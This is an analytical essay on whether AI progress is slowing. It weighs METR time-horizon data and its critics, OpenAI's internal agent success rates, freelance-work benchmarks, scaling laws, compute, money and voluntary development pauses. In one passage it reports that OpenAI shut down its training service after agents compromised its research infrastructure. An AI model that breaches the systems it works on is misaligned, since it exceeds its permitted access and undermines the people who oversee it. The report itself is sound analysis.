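He is right that the sample is small. METR typically has about four timed attempts per task, and Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks METR uses an expert's estimate instead of timed attempts. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, the two collections that hold the longer tasks.

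Measured task length also depends heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some jobs from METR's own software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project. Where the gap is this large, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to only two to eight hours of work for someone who knows the project well.

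If all the times are wrong by the same factor, the slope of the trend stays the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, even an 18-fold error would change the date at which models reach a given task length by only about 15 months. Witkin's criticism of the sample is therefore a good reason to distrust any particular number of hours, but not the doubling time, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks.

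METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

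METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, which leaves out people who might have succeeded if they had worked longer. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This implies that METR's numbers are too low, whereas critics usually argue that they are too high.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, METR has underestimated how long those tasks would take an average professional. Correcting for this would lengthen the newest models' horizons most and make the estimated growth faster. For example, doubling Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 24 hours while leaving GPT-4's unchanged would shorten the average doubling time between them by about 12%. If METR instead overestimated how long the longest tasks take, correcting for that would make the estimated growth slower.

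The choice of tasks can affect the estimated doubling time more than errors in timing them. ErnestScribbler kept METR's tasks and varied the human completion times. When METR changed the tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but Nguyen and Fithian question it as a scale because they found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. They replaced METR's straight line in log time with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. On their scale, a rise from 4 to 15 minutes may be only a small gain in ability.

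This finding makes the recent acceleration more impressive. In the METR figures that Lee lists, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. Models crossed most of the easy range in that period, yet each doubling took about six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew 18-fold and each doubling took about three and a half months, even though longer tasks were getting steadily harder. Even at the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, each doubling took less than five months.

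These criticisms cast much more doubt on any particular number of hours than on the growth in time horizons. That growth was roughly exponential from 2019 to early 2026 and became faster, and none of the reanalyses shows a slowdown. The evidence that it continued through the rest of 2026 depends on METR's estimates of how long tasks would take people, and nobody has timed people on most of those tasks.

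## Whether longer benchmark tasks mean more real work done

A program can score every task behind METR's time horizons, but most paid work can't be scored that way. Kwa and colleagues, quoted by Witkin, list other differences: none of their tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and very few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks, that goals may change halfway, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

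If these differences make real work harder by a constant factor, useful ability is lower than the benchmark suggests but grows just as fast. If they matter more as tasks get longer, useful work could level off while METR's graph keeps rising. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures from their own research that help distinguish these cases.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would have taken four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The later figures are from October.

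OpenAI described the method in an earlier post in the series, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier reviews the jobs staff gave to coding agents, estimates how long a person would have taken, and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out jobs whose outcome was still uncertain, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It changed some of the method for November.

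The task lengths are machine estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its original tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also bias the result. If failed jobs tend to end without a clear outcome, the true success rate is lower than the published one.

Agents do much better at some kinds of work than at others. The table combines figures from OpenAI's own summary, the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may include some of the narrower ones.

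| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Coding jobs are near the bottom of this order even though code is easier to test than a written summary, so the idea that AI is best at work a computer can check does not predict the order well. A likely reason for coding's low position is that the code in these jobs has to fit into a large existing system, while METR's tasks are self-contained.

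Counting only unaided successes also leaves out much of the work that agents help with. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Staff value this shared work highly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

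### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that these data show that the well-known forecasts are badly misleading. He starts by estimating the benchmark horizons of models that METR has not tested, using a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon.

He then estimates from OpenAI's chart that the real-world 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, a figure he had already raised to allow for vague or unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. The corresponding benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

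A rough check supports both sides of the comparison with OpenAI. METR's formula relating success rate to task length needs only two data points, and OpenAI's October figures provide them. If the tasks in each band are placed at its geometric midpoint (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes), the formula gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. On the benchmark side, METR's latest estimate of GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a work week. The 80% horizon is usually a fifth of the 50% horizon, so it would be about eight hours.

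### Whose hours, and which tasks

Much of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, it would assign the same job a much shorter time than METR would. A tenfold correction would shrink Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four.

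At 50% success, this difference could explain the whole gap. Forty hours is 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes, which is at the top of the range METR found when it compared contractors' times with those of the people who maintained its code. But OpenAI says only that the classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If that means a newcomer, this correction doesn't apply and the gap remains. OpenAI could check whose times the estimates match by timing both its own staff and outside programmers on a sample of the jobs.

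Ambiguous requests explain less. Suppose 10% of the jobs were impossible because the request was unclear or the necessary data did not exist. An agent would then need to succeed on 89% of the remaining jobs to reach 80% overall. Leaving out the impossible jobs would raise the 80% horizon in the rough calculation from 16 to 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes, which is less than a threefold increase. Naam's figure already includes a correction of this kind.

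The choice of which jobs to delegate could affect the trend in success rates more than their level. OpenAI warns that its success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. Between January and August, its staff made much more use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. In a made-up example, agents always succeed on 75% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones. If the share of easy jobs grows from 5% to 47%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

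Such a large shift within one length band in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. Researchers have also started handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates and hide some of the improvement. Rerunning a fixed sample of the March jobs with each new model would remove both effects where the code and data from that time still exist.

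### Whether the gap is widening

More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is falling further behind METR's trend and AI 2027, based on its growth between June and October. The next table applies the same rough calculation to OpenAI's March and October figures.

| Required success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 3.8 months |
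| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

In OpenAI's own work, the length of tasks that agents could complete at a 35% or 50% success rate grew about as fast as METR's time horizons, which have doubled every three and a half to seven months, depending on the period. At an 80% success rate, task length hardly grew. The agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, but by October it reduced them by only a little over a third.

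This pattern could arise if many of the remaining failures have little to do with task length. An agent that lacks permission to open a file it needs will fail whether the job takes ten minutes or ten hours. Such failures would keep the 80% horizon short until someone fixed the causes, even while agents became able to do much longer jobs.

The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because both bands of tasks have success rates far below 80%. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the doubling time at 80% would be under eight months instead of 19. Naam's estimate should be better than this one because he had monthly data and could also use other task lengths.

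Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. This comparison doesn't depend on a fitted curve, and it implies that the length of task agents could handle at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started to delegate easier jobs.

Naam's comparison also covers only four months, from June to October. OpenAI reports that its internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, it would rise about 5.5 points in four months, or one doubling by Naam's rule. The widening gap he describes therefore depends on whether the 80% horizon doubled in that time, and METR's estimates for a single model are often uncertain by a factor of two.

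The four months were also unusual. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service its training ran on, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then restored the service with heavy restrictions. These restrictions may have made some research jobs harder for agents, which would lower their success without any change in ability.

Growth can also fall short of a forecast without slowing down. A quantity that keeps doubling every 12 months falls further behind one that doubles every four, but it isn't approaching a ceiling. To show a slowdown, Naam would have to find that the real-world horizon grew more slowly from June to October than it had before June. He instead compares it with the path that AI 2027 and METR's trend predicted.

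Benchmarks may still exaggerate how fast AI is improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's capabilities index consists of easily checked tasks and may overstate real gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between OpenAI's internal results and METR's original tasks.

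### Work that needs judgement

In one of the judgement tasks that METR added in November 2026, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Designing such tests is part of METR's job, so its staff can recognise a useful design. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of the AI designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

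The designs did improve over time. A year earlier, METR placed the best models "clearly below the bar" on this task, whereas newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". These grades can show that designs are improving but not how fast, because nobody knows how much better a design must be to move up one grade. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

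Infobae reports similar complaints from OpenAI's researchers, who say that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking before anyone builds on it. An agent can therefore pass every test in a coding task and still spend a week on an experiment that wasn't worth running.

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, which covers a wider range of jobs. In the November round that Hong reported, all six models fell short of the employee standard, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people, which makes it harder for a model to improve its drafts without outside help.

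In the same round, benchmark scores predicted useful work only loosely. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the staff tasks and Astra 65%. One more point on the index may therefore bring a large gain in practical work or none. However, Epoch AI is a single small employer whose staff mostly do research and analysis.

### Other kinds of digital work

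Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to ordinary paid work. It describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, with a median length of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. It leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, so its projects are still more clearly defined than much freelance work.

Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks, which is longer than the median project takes. If software horizons carried over to other fields, a model that strong should complete more than half of these projects, but Claude Fable 5, which was released later, completed about 16%.

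The completion rate is low but rising quickly. The odds of success have grown more than sevenfold since the index launched, or nearly three doublings in about eight months, though not all of this gain came from better models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that newer models are not always better. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 1.25% of jobs, less than some much older systems.

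In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across fields, using existing benchmarks and measured or estimated human times. The best models had horizons of around an hour or more on coding, mathematics and science questions, but only about two minutes on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. Horizons differed by a factor of more than 100 across the benchmarks, but most were growing exponentially, often at least as fast as in METR's original software series. This suggests that there was no general slowdown outside software in the digital fields compared.

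Success rates for unaided agents don't measure how much more a person gets done with a better model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested this by randomly assigning participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asking them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a saving of almost half on top of whatever Opus 4.6 had already saved. This was a pilot with one task, and the speed of a script is easy to measure, so the saving may be smaller on work that needs more judgement.

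### A lower level, a slower rate or a flattening

There is strong evidence that agents perform at a lower level on real work. They do much worse on OpenAI's and Google's own jobs, on freelance projects and on Epoch AI's staff work than their software horizons suggest, though the exact size of the gap depends on how long a person would take. But a lower level by itself only delays when AI can do a given job. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's latest rate and about three years at its long-run rate. Naam himself makes this point, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

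A slower rate would matter much more. If the 80% horizon in real work doubles every 19 months, it will take nearly eight years to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. The evidence for such a slow rate covers only high success rates at one company over a few months. At lower success rates, OpenAI's figures show growth about as fast as METR's.

These results are a good reason to expect AI to take over real jobs later than METR's graph suggests, but none of them shows that progress is flattening or that AI's ability is close to a ceiling. Google has published figures for only one period, which give no growth rate. OpenAI's March and October figures give an average rate but can't show whether growth slowed in between. METR's graders and the Remote Labor Index both recorded improvement, including on work that a computer can't easily check.

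## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

AI's abilities have grown while AI companies used far more compute, data and money each year. If they can no longer increase these inputs as quickly, progress could slow even if their methods still work. How much it would slow depends on how much improvement each extra chip or dollar brings.

### What each improvement costs

A base model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss, and the loss falls smoothly as developers add training compute C. The usual formula for this, a scaling law, is

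L(C) = a · C^(−b) + L0

L0 is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The term a · C^(−b) is the avoidable error. Researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller training runs.

Google DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study implies that the exponent b is small, about 0.15. At that value, ten times as much compute removes only 29% of the avoidable error. Halving that error takes about 100 times as much compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 100.

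A company that adds the same number of chips every year gets less from each addition. Going from one unit of compute to two doubles the supply, but going from ten to eleven adds only 10%. Steady progress has depended on exponentially growing inputs, helped by better algorithms that get more out of the same compute.

### Training compute, chips and power

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production.

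Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 would have led to training runs of more than 10^27 FLOP by 2026, but many leading models have stayed far below that. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread, notes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more.

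The blog gleech estimates that two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, took about 4 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Some frontier models of 2026 took less than a third as much. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain. His disclosure is good evidence that progress in 2026 did not depend on ever larger single training runs. Runs could also still grow a lot, since Epoch AI's projected limit for 2030 is 2,000 times the level that most of these 2026 models stayed under. Compute still matters, because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

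Companies held back from larger training runs partly because they were short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Repeating that increase every two years would require tenfold growth in compute each year, which Josh You called unrealistic. Repeating it every three years would require nearly fivefold growth a year, which he considered ambitious but perhaps feasible.

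By spring 2026 the shortage had pushed up the price of compute. The cost of renting it had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in four months, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd also noted that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic had brought forward some of its future progress through an increase in size that it could not repeat at every release.

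### Human text and synthetic data

The Chinchilla study found that developers should enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion. Data then grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the text.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. It projected that developers would exhaust that stock between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. By the square-root rule, 20 times as much text supports 400 times as much compute, or 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer whose runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4 would reach that level in early 2028. Anthropic, whose runs are smaller, would take longer.

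Developers can also train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. A model attempts many problems, a checker discards the failures, and the next model learns from the rest. This works best on tasks whose answers can be checked. On other tasks, a weak judge lets bad examples through, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge did with freelance projects.

Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the unfiltered output of earlier models lose the rarer features of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can largely avoid this by keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it. A shortage of human text would therefore probably slow progress most in fields where nobody can easily check the answers.

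### Money

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The build-out has pushed free cash flow below zero at Alphabet and Meta. Their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investment, so they have to draw on savings or raise money from outside.

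Annual investment is a better measure of the growth rate. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). If their spending kept growing 1.8 times a year, it would reach almost $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. This growth rate is therefore unlikely to last beyond the end of the decade unless AI brings in enormous revenue.

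Even now, spending is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs once did. If compute gets 30% cheaper each year, spending 1.8 times as much buys about 2.6 times the compute. At that rate, single runs can grow four- or fivefold a year only by using a rising share of a company's chips, and their growth must slow once they use all of them.

Revenue has grown faster than spending. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. The faster growth came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. He wondered whether Anthropic could sustain that rate once it had little market share left to take from OpenAI.

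Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, though even 47% would multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year if it continued. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, or 13 times its annualised revenue. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, annualised revenue would reach $895 billion in less than two years. At 15% a quarter, it would take more than four and a half. Spending on this scale is a bet that revenue will keep multiplying, and a few disappointing quarters could slow the growth of compute well before chips or electricity ran out.

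### How OpenAI's prediction error has fallen

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The losses are log-perplexities (the average of −ln p) on internal OpenAI code that the company keeps out of training. Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's series with Anthropic's own capabilities index. The table combines the losses from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* with Kaplan's figures, which appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

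| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (September 2024) | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | 149 |
| The model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics (2026) | about 0.76 | – |

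If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

The loss hardly moved for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The loss fell by about 0.14 from o3 to the mathematics model, compared with 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation.

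Base models started to improve again in 2026, so their stall in 2025 was not a permanent ceiling. This is evidence against the model by Ge and colleagues, who were right about the stall but treated base models as a component that had levelled off.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The set of test code is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress between those two models. That change would not explain the later fall unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the low values are less likely to come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's training data. *Measuring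 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the losses of Anthropic's Claude models have also fallen over time.

The size of the advance this fall represents depends on the floor L0, which nobody knows. With b at 0.15, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 7 times as much compute if the floor were 0.3, 21 times if it were 0.5, and about 300 times if it were 0.65. Better algorithms can substitute for some of the extra compute.

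Because the floor is unknown, the loss is also a poor guide to a ceiling on ability. Pachocki expects the loss curve to flatten as it nears the floor, and expects each small drop in loss to then bring a larger increase in intelligence. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but a flattening curve would show only that models had little predictable code left to learn.

### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-off boost

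The steep rise in time horizons since 2024 may have come from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning. It initially used a tiny share of developers' compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total supply. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows fortyfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on it can grow only fourfold a year, which is why some forecasters expected time horizons to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

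Ord gives another reason to expect the boost to fade. In pretraining, which produces a base model by training on text, the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information. Longer tasks make this worse because each result takes more computation. His essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI), describes the shift to reinforcement learning as the end of a remarkable era of scaling up pretraining.

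Kaplan's comparison strongly supports the claim that reinforcement learning supplied much of the growth in that period. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose 22 points in less than a year. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but scored 12 points below o3. Scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. The comparison can't separate reinforcement learning from other changes made after pretraining, such as better tools or longer reasoning.

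Reasoning models explain the timing less well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI dates the corresponding change in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Unless the earlier date is a statistical accident, something besides reasoning models was already speeding up progress.

Critics of the one-off argument reply that developers never exhausted the gains from pretraining. According to gleech, developers turned away from it because they had found an easier way to improve models. On this view, companies go back to larger or better base models when reinforcement learning becomes the more expensive option. Each method also makes the other more effective, since a model's successful attempts can become training data for its successor, and a stronger base model succeeds more often during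 reinforcement learning.

Events in 2026 favour the critics so far. OpenAI's base models began to improve again at about the time reinforcement learning was expected to run short of compute. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months, so the expected return to seven-month doublings has not happened. But METR's estimates of recent growth are too uncertain to rule it out, and the forecast period lasts another year.

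The argument could hold for reinforcement learning but not for AI as a whole if base models have become the main source of progress. To find out, outsiders would need to know how developers divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things developers should report, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Regular figures that listed reinforcement learning separately would show how much room it had left to grow.

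### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower growth in compute would affect METR's trend. They make the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, and they assume that algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Slower growth in compute therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

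From 2018 to 2025, both OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew exponentially. In the model, this implies that

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with a constant c, where each growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the time horizon. A doubling time of 3.6 months then becomes 7.2 months. The table applies this to a horizon of 40 hours, METR's approximate figure for GPT-6 Astra.

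| Time from now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 400 hours | 130 hours |
| Two years | 4,100 hours | 400 hours |
| Three years | 41,000 hours | 1,300 hours |

After three years the slower path is behind by a factor of 32, but it is still exponential and has no ceiling. Even if compute stopped growing, under the equation for algorithms their efficiency would keep rising without reaching a plateau, with each doubling taking 2^β times as long as the last.

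Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which imply that compute will grow at about its old pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the forecast, this slowdown delays a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that milestone later and more of the progress toward it happens during the slower period.

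Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Under the theory, time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the line bent slightly at the top, and the researchers do not consider two families decisive.

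Their forecast also depends on a link between compute and time horizons that may have weakened. Until 2025 the two grew at nearly the same rate at OpenAI. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow tenfold a year, a rate that You thought unrealistic for compute. If better algorithms are permanently making up the difference, a compute slowdown will slow time horizons less than the forecast implies. If the difference came from a temporary boost to reinforcement learning, growth in time horizons will slow even without a compute slowdown. The model also assumes that experiments are limited by compute and not by researchers' labour, which rules out a surge in progress from AI that does the research itself.

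### Slowdowns by choice

Companies can also make progress appear to stop by not releasing their best models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers only public models, so its graph would flatten if companies stopped releasing better ones, even if their internal models kept improving.

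A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it shifts the public curve later without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes the curve less steep. If the delay rises from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in that year, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months looks like 5.4. Once the delay stops growing, the public doubling time returns to 3.6 months.

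Holding back releases does not slow the growth of AI ability, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, but limiting compute or automated research does. A single cut in compute has less effect than one might expect, because each further step in ability requires multiplying compute. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, losing half of it sets the company back six months.

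Some developers have already slowed their own training. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but delayed this by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment first. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a six-week delay would make it about a quarter shorter on any given date. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check that the delay took place. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. After a security incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for deployment, according to Gear Live (2026).

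Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, set partly in terms of loss, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Such a limit would deliberately cap base models, but Kaplan objects that developers could still improve them with reinforcement learning. He notes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished models.

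Governments could turn voluntary pauses into binding ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He presents his proposals as a minimum for legislation, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by pausing advanced AI development, but Congress has not passed it.

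Local voters can restrict the supply of compute by blocking data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and opponents won nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Companies can often build elsewhere, so a local ban may only add delay and cost. If enough places refuse, compute will grow more slowly, and some years later time horizons probably will too.

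## Whether AI research done by AI offsets diminishing returns

Improvements to AI software tend to get harder to find, but AI systems do more of the research each year. If their contribution grows faster than the difficulty, progress could speed up even as compute growth slows. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues does not account for this possibility.

### The feedback loop and its threshold

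Economists describe the loop with a growth model that Charles Jones devised in 1995 for research in general. Let A be software efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If developers can match last year's model with half the compute, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

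In the model, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

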